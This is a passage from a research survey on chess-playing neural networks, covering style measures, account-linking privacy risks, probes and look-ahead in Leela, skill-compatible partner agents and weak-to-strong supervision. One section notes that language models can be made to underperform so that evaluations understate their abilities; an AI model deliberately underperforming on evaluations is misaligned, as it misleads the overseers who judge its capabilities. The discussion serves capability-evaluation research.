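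Their new measure compares whole collections of moves. A program compresses the boards before and after each move into a point on a map, and divides the map into a grid of 15 by 15 cells. Let P be the share of a player's moves that falls in each cell, Q the same for the model, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

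Two sets of games by the same player were at most 0.069 apart, while sets by different players were at least 0.101 apart. The models' average distances from the players were 0.159 for plain Maia-2, 0.141 for the fitted version and 0.101 for the version with search. By this measure, the version with search came closest to the players' style, although it matched the fewest moves.

There is reason to doubt this, because Maia-2 and the fitted version always played their likeliest move, which makes their choices too uniform. A search that spreads the choices out could bring the distribution closer to any player's, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing may explain part of the improvement. One could test this by sampling moves from plain Maia-2 according to its probabilities. If that also lowered the distance, it would show that variety alone can improve the result. Players from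 the same era tended to be closer together, so the distances between players may also reflect the fashions of their times.

### When two models play each other

In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. He modelled each player using only games against opponents outside the group. He then had the models play each other and compared the results with the 1,609 games the eight had played against one another.

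One of his two methods replaced the rating input with a personal vector, and the other used a personal vector to re-rank the five most likely moves. He compared the models' games with the real ones using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share of each result. If a real pair drew 60% of their games and won 20% each, and their models drew 50% and won 25% each, the distance would be ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10.

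| | Results | Openings |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal models | 0.164 | 0.554 |
| Personal vector as input | 0.150 | 0.537 |
| Personal re-ranking | 0.163 | 0.437 |

Re-ranking made the openings much more realistic but not the results. To check that the improvement came from the individual players, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight names. The correct assignment matched the real openings best.

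Each pair had only 25 to 131 real games, so even a perfect model would show some distance from them. He estimates that samples this small would alone produce an opening distance of about 0.38 for the impersonal models and 0.32 for the re-ranked ones. About half of the apparent improvement may come from the personal models using fewer openings, which makes small samples less noisy. The rest is evidence that models built separately can predict which openings two people will play against each other. They predict much less about who will win, perhaps because these players are so close in strength. The models also can't resign or agree to a draw.

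### Privacy

Chess players often have more than one account. A professional may use an anonymous one to try out new ideas before a tournament, and others may not want to be watched. Lichess publishes the games from all these accounts. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* discusses how a recognition program could link them and might reveal when someone is online. It suggests that most players would be surprised by how few games recognition takes.

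The risk depends on what the person searching already knows. In all the tests, the right player was among the candidates. Accuracy fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates, and Lichess has about 11 million players, so someone who searched the whole site for the owner of an anonymous account would mostly get wrong answers and might accuse the wrong person. But someone who had already narrowed the search to a few hundred players could probably identify the owner from 100 games. The tests also divided each account's games at random, so both halves came from the same years and reflected the same habits. Two accounts that one person uses for different purposes may be harder to match.

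Players can partly protect themselves by playing different openings on each account, since the program placed one player's games with different first moves as far apart as games by two different people. This takes effort and means giving up the positions they know best. It also leaves protection up to the players, who may not know that such programs exist.

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* warns that a player could practise against a model of a future opponent, and that cheats could use models of individual players to avoid detection. Players have always studied their opponents' published games, but a model can also predict an opponent's moves in positions the opponent has never reached. The researchers hid the usernames of the people they modelled, though anyone can download the same games and repeat the work. None of these studies describes asking the players for their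 consent.

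## What the networks represent

Move-matching accuracy and playing strength depend only on the moves a program chooses, and two programs can choose the same move for different reasons. One may recapture a piece because people nearly always do, and another because it has calculated that every other move loses. To tell such cases apart, researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the network turns a board position into a move.

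### Linear probes

A single activation seldom has an obvious meaning, so researchers look for information spread across many of them. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses a layer's activations to predict whether a concept applies to the position, such as "the player to move can capture the queen". For a yes-or-no concept, the formula is

P(concept applies) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · z + b)))

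Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one for each activation), and b is a constant. Suppose a layer's three activations are 0.5, 2 and 1, the weights are 1, 2 and −1, and b is −3. The weighted sum plus b is 0.5 + 4 − 1 − 3 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. Researchers label thousands of positions, fit w and b to most of them without changing the network, and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.

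A probe's high accuracy shows that the layer carries information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the network computed the concept, because the board already determines the answer. Researchers therefore check how well the same kind of probe does on the raw board. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, a probe for danger to the king might succeed by counting nearby enemy pieces.

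A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network chooses a different move. Low probe accuracy is also inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to test whether it still developed human ideas about chess. They saved copies of the network throughout a million-step training run and fitted probes at every layer. The concepts they tested included the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 they specified themselves, such as forks, pins and open files.

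Many of the concepts started to become readable around step 32,000. By step 64,000, a probe halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation. Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed them. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, never became readable. Information about threats was clearest in the early layers and then faded, perhaps because the network had already used it.

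McGrath and colleagues also examined which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material (the number and type of pieces) became important first during training, followed by king safety and mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, found the same order when he compared games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 misjudged material, and the version from step 32,000 understood material but underestimated attacks on the king.

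AlphaZero came to play the popular human openings by narrowing its choice of first moves, whereas people broadened theirs. In the surviving games from 1400 to 1800, White almost always began with the king's pawn, and players took up the alternatives over the following centuries. The spread of their first moves grew from the equivalent of 1.3 equally likely moves to 3.7. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and ended with the equivalent of about seven or eight. The early human figure comes from only 135 games, and the final figures aren't directly comparable because AlphaZero's training deliberately adds some random moves.

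Chance also influenced what AlphaZero learned. In the Ruy Lopez, a very common opening, two of four training runs gave one reply for Black a probability of about 90%, and the other two preferred a different reply almost as strongly. AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond human ideas, since *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in its games that human games lack.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

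The probes could also detect from AlphaZero's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, a hint that the network looks at least one move ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in a 15-layer Leela network that treats each square as a token. They switched off Leela's search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. They chose about 22,500 Lichess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

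Their first test, activation patching, shows whether the network uses the information it stores in a given place. They changed a detail of the board that affected the best move and ran the network on both versions. They then reran it on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the correct move less likely, the network had been using the information stored there.

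Replacing the layer 10 activations of the square where the third ply would land, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The same replacement on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

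The second test examined an attention head, one of 24 attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. This head often passes information from the third ply's destination back to the first ply's destination. When Jenner and colleagues set only that connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect. Finally, a probe identified the third ply's destination in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

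The first two tests make the evidence much stronger than a probe alone would, because they showed that changing the network's calculation changed its output. But the puzzles probably require look-ahead, and the paper doesn't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar signs of look-ahead for the fifth ply and weaker ones for the seventh. The effects depended heavily on the kind of position. The attention head that stood out in the earlier study mattered most when the opponent captured the piece moved on the first ply and the third ply went to a different square. Cruz also tested puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Disrupting the follow-up to one of them often raised the probability of the other, which suggests that the network compares lines of play. Cruz could not determine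 whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Even if a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the same Leela network's output stage to each intermediate layer to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer yielded the correct move but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles, where a probe could identify the third-ply move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

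About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers favour safety too strongly. They tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the network's activations while it runs. When the pattern made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Random patterns helped far less.

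Caution therefore seems to be a cause of the failures. It is less clear that steering only recovered solutions the network had already found, because with the same steering the network also solved 34% of the puzzles in a separate, more general set that no layer had solved before. Aggressive moves often work in puzzles, so a bolder network would solve more of them even if it had not already found the solutions.

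*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looks similar in a newer Leela network. White's queen could give checkmate at once, but the network gave that move a probability of only 29% and preferred a pawn capture, at 36%. The researchers split the network's activations into features, patterns that each respond to something specific on the board. When they suppressed the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91%. They attribute the error to too much weight on defence, though this explanation rests on a single position.

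Across many positions, the 100 features that most influenced the network's most likely move overlapped by an average of only 7% with the 100 that most influenced its second most likely move. The network therefore seems to assess rival moves largely in parallel.

### Does a simulated novice lack knowledge?

A gap between what a network computes and what it plays might also explain how one network can imitate both novices and experts. For the same position, Maia-2 may predict a blunder at one rating input and the best move at another. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked in *Playing Dumb* whether a low rating input removes knowledge from the network's activations or changes how the network uses that knowledge.

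One dataset contains 1.15 million Lichess positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but predicts the engine's best move at every rating from some higher level up. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points.

They then defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Of these, 128 concern threats on individual squares, such as whether the player attacks an enemy piece on e5 more times than the opponent defends it. The other 44 cover the safety of kings and queens, forks, pins, and longer-lasting features such as control of an open file. In 93.6% of the positions, Maia-2's high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that its low-rating move failed to deal with.

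Jiao and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept at each of Maia-2's 11 rating levels. Half of each probe's positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed from the lowest rating to the highest, so the probes could still detect the concepts when Maia-2 played like a novice. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest.

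The researchers then tested whether those activations could be used to choose better moves. They froze everything except the network's output layer, which turns the last 1,024 activations into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the parameters. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they trained a separate output layer to choose the best move regardless of the rating input. In new positions, best-move accuracy in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

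They also tried steering, which left Maia-2's parameters unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. For each concept, they found the features that best distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it, then multiplied the strength of up to 20 of these by a factor between 2 and 20 while Maia-2 ran. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. The probes' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

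| Rating input | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200 to 1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400 to 1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600 to 1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800 to 1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that setting Maia-2 to a low rating mainly changes how the knowledge in its activations affects its choice of move.

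### Does retraining reveal a skill or add one?

The starting figure of 14.4% is low partly because the set was chosen to include only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest rating level. All the correct answers in the lowest band therefore come from the next level up. The table describes positions where the rating input makes a large difference, and Maia-2 ordinarily plays better than this at low ratings.

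Maia-2's design also makes the probe result less surprising. The ratings enter only at its two transformer blocks, after earlier layers have processed the board. These blocks add to their input instead of replacing it, so much of what the earlier layers compute can pass through at any rating. Jiao and colleagues don't report how well probes do on the raw board or an untrained network, which would show how much of the 96% depends on what Maia-2 has learned. Their concepts also describe only the current board, so the result doesn't rule out that Maia-2 looks fewer moves ahead at low ratings.

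The new output layers in the retraining test can only re-weight the activations they receive, so the information needed to pick out the right move must already have been there. The researchers also checked whether the layers had learned to play better chess. When they trained the layers only on activations from the highest rating, accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%, so the gain hardly depends on training with low-rating activations. They then applied each layer to positions selected for other concepts. At ratings of 1200 and above, it did worse on average than Maia-2's original layer, so retraining had not improved its play in general.

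The second check's result could also have a less favourable explanation. In every position used for a concept, the best move deals with that concept. If the concept is a poorly defended piece on e5, the new layer can learn to favour captures on e5, which works in its own test positions but fails elsewhere. Matching each position with the right layer gave Maia-2 a hint about which threat mattered. Steering gave a similar hint by amplifying the relevant features in positions where responding to them was correct.

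A beginner whose coach says to look at e5 will often find the right move. The beginner knew enough to find it, but picking out the threat that matters is also a chess skill, and the coach supplied it. Researchers could measure the effect of the hint by including positions where the threat is present but the best move ignores it.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied what the rating input changes in Maia-3. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. As the rating rose, the heads that affected the score most were deeper in the network. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of these heads increased by 0.88 of a layer in the eight-layer network. One early head contributed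 about the same amount at every rating, while the contributions of two later heads grew fourfold to eightfold.

The shift also occurred for blunders, which become less likely as the rating rises, so it doesn't just reflect growing confidence in good moves. Litman suggests that the early head identifies pieces worth attacking and the later ones compute the geometry of the knight's move. This fits the idea that basic information is present at every rating but is used more at high ratings. But the later heads may also compute something at high ratings that they don't compute at low ones, which would be knowledge that the 172 concepts don't cover.

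### Simulated novices and real ones

Maia-2 uses the same parameters to predict experts' and novices' moves, and its training doesn't reward erasing a concept when the rating is low. A person rated 1000, however, may never have learned the concept, so the result doesn't show that real novices know more than their moves suggest. The original Maia network trained on players rated 1100 would make a useful comparison, because its training did less to reward learning concepts that those players miss.

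Jiao and colleagues see this as a warning for education, where researchers have begun to use language models as simulated students. A simulated student can make the same mistakes as a real one and still be a poor model of what the real student knows.

Jiao and colleagues draw a similar lesson for testing AI systems, which is that weak performance can understate what a model knows. Safety evaluators often judge what a model can do from how well it performs, and earlier studies have shown that prompts or further training can make language models underperform. They recommend testing models under varied instructions and roles, and checking whether limited interventions improve performance. Leela's discarded puzzle solutions support the same point, even though nobody had asked that network to play badly. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the way Maia-2 does, or that a weak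 answer means a model is deliberately hiding an ability.

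## Experiments with players, partners and supervisors

If a network contains knowledge that its moves don't show, it may also contain knowledge that people lack and could learn. Researchers have tried to teach some of this knowledge to grandmasters. Other researchers have trained engines to play alongside weaker partners, studied what people gained from practising against computers, and used chess puzzles to test whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger student.

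### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that are rare in human games and taught them to four of the world's best players. They described the work first in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, and then in a 2025 paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

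They represent a concept as a list of weights, v, on a layer's activations, as in a linear probe. But a probe needs labelled positions, and nobody can label positions for an idea that people don't have. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead. For each starting position, they took the continuation that the search preferred and one that it rated clearly worse, and recorded the network's activations at every step of both. They then looked for weights that satisfy

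v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activations after t steps of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ the activations after t steps of the worse one. Among the weights that satisfy this, they chose those with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. The result is a pattern that is more present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose than in the plan it rejected. Reversing the inequality finds patterns that AlphaZero avoids.

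They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. An idea that leads two such strong players to choose different moves is probably complicated. They applied two filters because most of the candidate ideas were still useless or already familiar.

The researchers first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

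The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns typical of AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns typical of grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better fit, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%. A "novel" concept therefore fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but some humans may still know it.

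In one example, a grandmaster develops a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The position is the same as the grandmaster's except for that pawn, which leaves Black's king weaker. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better, whereas White would be lost without the pawn on h6.

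#### The grandmasters' results

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

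| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. They solved 11 more puzzles in total, an average gain of 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small, because the differences between concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still more than chance would produce, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

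Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the trial tested each concept on only one person, with four puzzles before studying and about four after. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but one round could still have been harder by chance.

The study also had no control group. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen surprising moves by AlphaZero may start looking for surprising moves in general, and would then do better on the new puzzles without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. In their test on networks, they ruled it out by training some copies on unrelated AlphaZero positions. The same comparison with people would need a second group of grandmasters,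 or concepts that each player was tested on but never taught.

In the trial, some of the best players in the world chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its play. The players' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans behind these moves. Players described one move as "something new" and another idea as useful but "not natural".

#### Explanations in words

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, whereas *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes a trial of written explanations. The trial uses 30 puzzles in three sets of ten. Each participant solves one set without help, one with a strategy taken from a human author's published solutions, and one with a strategy written by a language model. Three versions of the test rotate the sets so that every puzzle appears under every condition. If one set is easier, it raises the scores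 for all three conditions equally.

The strategy stays on the screen while the participant plays, so the trial measures how useful an explanation is during play. To test whether people learned anything, the researchers would have to remove the text and set new puzzles, as Schut and colleagues did.

### Engines that share a game with a weaker partner

People who copy one move from a strong engine often don't know what to do next, so the engine's advice can be useless to them. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that allow for this and tested them in two formats in which a strong and a weak program play as a team.

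In the tag-team format, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult. In hand and brain, a variant that people also play for fun, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. In most of the tests, the weak partner was the Maia network trained on players rated 1100. The opposing team paired an identical Maia with a version of Leela rated about 3050.

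Suppose the best move in a hand-and-brain game is a knight sacrifice that gives a 70% chance of winning. If the brain says "knight", the hand finds the sacrifice only 20% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move that gives 40%, so the team's chance of winning is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46%. If every sensible bishop move gives 55%, the brain should say "bishop". Leela would say "knight" because it chooses as if it were making the move itself.

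Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of partner-aware agent:

- The expector does the calculation above. In the tag-team format, it considers every combination of who might play the next two moves and chooses the move with the best average outcome. It needs a model of its partner and a strong engine to evaluate positions.
- The tree agent is Maia with a search added, so it expects everyone to play like Maia. It uses no strong engine at all.
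- The attuned agent is Leela with some further training on 10,000 games between Leela–Maia teams.

The table shows each agent's score with Maia as its partner against Leela and Maia. The last column shows how the tag-team version of each agent did against Leela in ordinary chess. Where the paper gives two figures for the same match-up, the table shows the range.

| Agent | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
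|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents were much weaker than Leela at chess but beat it as partners. A team of two Maias lost heavily (last row), so weakness alone doesn't make a good partner.

#### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

In the expector's tag-team games, its own moves lowered its chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the Maia on its team lost an average of 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team. The expector therefore lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela, but its partner lost 0.84 points less than Leela's partner, a difference four times as large.

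Much of that difference came from the opponents' mistakes. Hamade and colleagues built one version of the expector that could only set problems for the opposing team's next move, and another that could only make things easier for its own partner. The first scored 62.5% and the second 57%. In hand and brain, Maia played slightly worse with the tree agent's guidance than it would have alone, and the team won partly because its moves led the other side into larger errors.

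The 57% result is therefore more relevant to anyone who wants an engine that helps people, because a coach or an assistant usually has no weak player on the other side to exploit.

#### Unfamiliar partners

In these tests, the expector and the tree agent had an exact copy of their partner. Hamade and colleagues also tried partners that the agents hadn't been designed for. With the Maia network for players rated 1900, the expector built for the 1100 network scored 53% in the tag-team format, and the tree agent fell to 41.5%. Agents built for the stronger Maia all scored above 50% with the weaker one. The researchers suggest that agents designed for weak players take risks to exploit mistakes, which backfire when those mistakes don't happen.

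The next experiment used models of 23 individual Lichess players as partners, and the expector relied on the Maia network nearest to each player's rating. The expector's median score was 53.3%, and it scored significantly above 50% with 18 of the 23. When the partner was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as the 1100 network, the expector and the attuned agent designed for Maia both scored 44%. An agent therefore needs to predict which mistakes its partner will make, not just know how strong the partner is.

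No people took part, and the advantage might be smaller if they did, because an agent's model of a real partner would be much less accurate than an exact copy. The advantage fell from 16.5 points to 3.3 when the partner was unfamiliar, a model of one person instead of the generic Maia, and a real person may differ further from any model. Unlike Maia, people might also learn what a partner tends to set up for them and play better, or lose trust in a partner whose moves look weak.

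#### Trials with club players

Two small studies have put people in similar situations. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 members of a local chess club played hand and brain with Maia as their teammate, against a bot close to their own rating. They practised on four balanced positions to get a sense of their teammate, then played a full game. They knew their teammate was an AI, but not which program it was or how strong it was. This version of Maia played at a fixed rating of 1500 and didn't adjust its play to suit its partner, so the study examines how people behave in such a team and doesn't test the agents that Hamade and colleagues built.

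*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which move to recommend to a player. One assumes, as ordinary engines do, that the player will follow up perfectly. The other, called Valuemax, accounts for how the player is likely to continue. After testing Valuemax in simulations with a model of human play, the researchers recruited 20 players through local clubs and had each of them play with the different kinds of advice. Each player's results could then be compared with their own, so differences in skill between players would not distort the comparison. With only 20 people, though, a modest benefit would be hard to distinguish from luck unless each of them played many games.

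Strong players have also competed with engines as partners in "centaur" tournaments, where people may consult an engine during the game. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in conventional, centaur and engine-only tournaments, and concluded that using AI makes people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete. Skill at chess therefore seems to differ from skill at working with a chess engine, at least when the engine is much stronger than the person.

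### A weak supervisor and a stronger student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used chess puzzles as one of its tasks for studying how a weaker supervisor can teach a stronger learner. This problem matters in AI safety because people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. In the experiments, small language models stood in for the people and larger ones for the systems.

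The researchers trained a weak model on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. It then supplied its own answers, some of them wrong, to another 50,000 puzzles, and they trained a strong model on those. They tested on 5,000 more. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the share of puzzles the strong model solves when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, the student solves 40% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 70%. The student has recovered (40 − 30)/(70 − 30), or a quarter, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

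*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that student models recovered much of the performance gap on chess puzzles when they were only a little stronger than their supervisors, but the share they recovered fell as they grew larger. On language tasks, the share rose with the student's size and often exceeded 50% for the largest models. The chess results are more discouraging because the safety problem concerns students much stronger than their supervisors.

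The mistakes of many players partly cancel out, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A single supervisor's mistakes are more consistent, and a large student is better able to learn them. This may be why the larger students gained less, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does report that strong models overfit to weak labels. The paper also warns that its models had already seen chess games during their general training, so a strong one could solve puzzles without a supervisor. A high score after weak supervision may therefore come mostly from that earlier training.

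*Trust Functions* (2026) applies the same task to the Qwen3 language models, with a method in which the student learns when to trust the teacher's answers. The models get a list of the pieces and their squares instead of a game record, so they don't have to work out where everything is. A move counts as correct only if it matches the puzzle's labelled solution. Chess suits this research because an engine stronger than both models can check their answers. But a person supervising a model could do things the weak model wasn't allowed to do, such as ask for an explanation or play the position out.

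### What players gained from chess computers

The largest study of people learning from machines, *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023), uses data from decades before any of these experiments. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977, but Soviet players couldn't get one until about 1989, because the Soviet Union made none and a Western trade embargo blocked imports. The study used this delay to estimate how the computers affected people's play. Comparing owners with non-owners would be misleading, since ambitious players are more likely to buy a computer and would probably have improved more anyway.

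The data cover about 20,000 tournament players from 1970 to 2000 and more than 500,000 games. The study compares how Western players' ratings changed when computers became available with how Soviet players' ratings changed over the same years. It controls for each player's usual level, age, and anything that affected all players in a given year.

Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points on average. That gain increases a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. Western and Soviet players followed similar paths before 1977. Western players pulled ahead between 1977 and 1989, and the gap closed once computers reached the Soviet Union. When players from the two regions met, access raised a player's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points.

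The 11 points are an average over everyone who could have bought a computer, including those who never did. If half the players used one and nobody else benefited, the gain per user would be about 22 points.

Western Europe and the Soviet Union also differed in other ways in those years. The standard errors treat players as independent, but access varied only between the two regions, so a single regional change could have affected thousands of players. Gaessler and Piezunka ran several checks that make such explanations less likely.

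Early computers always opened the same way when they had White, so people usually took White when they practised. If practising against computers made them better, they should have improved more with White. Their average centipawn loss fell by 0.7 with White and by 0.4 with Black, and only the first change was statistically significant. This is weak evidence for the effect of practice, because the difference between the two changes could easily be due to chance.

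The comparison with the computers' strength is more persuasive. Early chess computers played like amateurs at best, and later ones reached grandmaster level. The benefit was concentrated among players weaker than the best computer on sale that year. It remained when Gaessler and Piezunka compared players only with others in the same region and year, which removes the effect of anything that affected a whole region at once. The pattern became much weaker when they repeated the analysis with the computers' ratings artificially raised by 250 or 500 points.

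Players in countries with fewer chess events per player gained more, as one would expect if computers replaced scarce human opponents. Players with access to chess computers also entered fewer tournaments. Vladimir Kramnik, who grew up in the Soviet Union, later said that the tools he had lacked as a young player included strong sparring partners that never tire.

#### What a computer opponent doesn't teach

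People who trained with computers seem to have learned less about exploiting opponents' mistakes. A serious error by the opponent raised a player's chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points without access to computers and by 29.6 points with access. Gaessler and Piezunka's explanation is that computers don't get tired or distracted, so people who practise against them see fewer human blunders.

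The difference is small and has another possible explanation. Players with access won more often even when the opponent didn't blunder, so there were fewer games in which a blunder could change the result. The early computers were weak players and made mistakes too, but presumably in different places from people, as weakened engines do now.

Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training program might teach more if it sometimes made human-like mistakes. Maia and Allie already make such mistakes. Allie's online trial measured how evenly it played against people, not whether they improved, so the suggestion still needs testing. Researchers could randomly assign players to practise against either a human-move model or a weakened engine of the same strength, then compare how well the two groups later play against people.

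### Engine ideas in human games

If players learn from engines, their games will come to contain engines' ideas. The clearest measurement of this comes from the board game Go. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves that professional Go players made before and after the public release of a program that had unexpectedly beaten the best of them. After the release, the professionals' moves improved and agreed more often with the program's suggestions. The improvement was greatest early in the game, when uncertainty is highest.

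This is harder to measure in chess than in Go, where a superhuman program appeared suddenly and researchers can compare play before and after. Chess engines improved gradually over decades, and players adopted them at different times. Gaessler and Piezunka provide some evidence, since the choices of players with access to computers became slightly closer to Stockfish's, at least with White. But a player who gets better will also agree more with a strong engine. To show that people copy engines, researchers would need to look for moves that engines favour but strong players used to reject. Schut and colleagues mention early work on whether players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas, some of which a popular book has analysed in detail.

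Engines trained by self-play remain a valid standard for grading human moves, because people learn from these engines and not the reverse. But when a player and an engine choose the same move, it no longer necessarily means that they found it independently. AlphaZero arrived at the popular human openings on its own, but a grandmaster in 2026 who plays Leela's first choice may have learned it from Leela.

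This also affects comparisons between engines and human-move models. Strong players probably study with engines more than weak players do, so some of Leela's higher match rate with strong players may come from that study rather than from a similar way of choosing moves. Removing the first ten plies of each game helps only partly, because serious players use engines to prepare much longer sequences.

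The best check would be to repeat the comparisons on games by people who had never used an engine. Tournament databases contain such games from before 1977, though mostly by strong players and without clock times. The Lichess archive begins in 2013, when anyone with a home computer could already run an engine stronger than the world champion, so it has no games from before engines.

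## How far results from chess carry to other decisions

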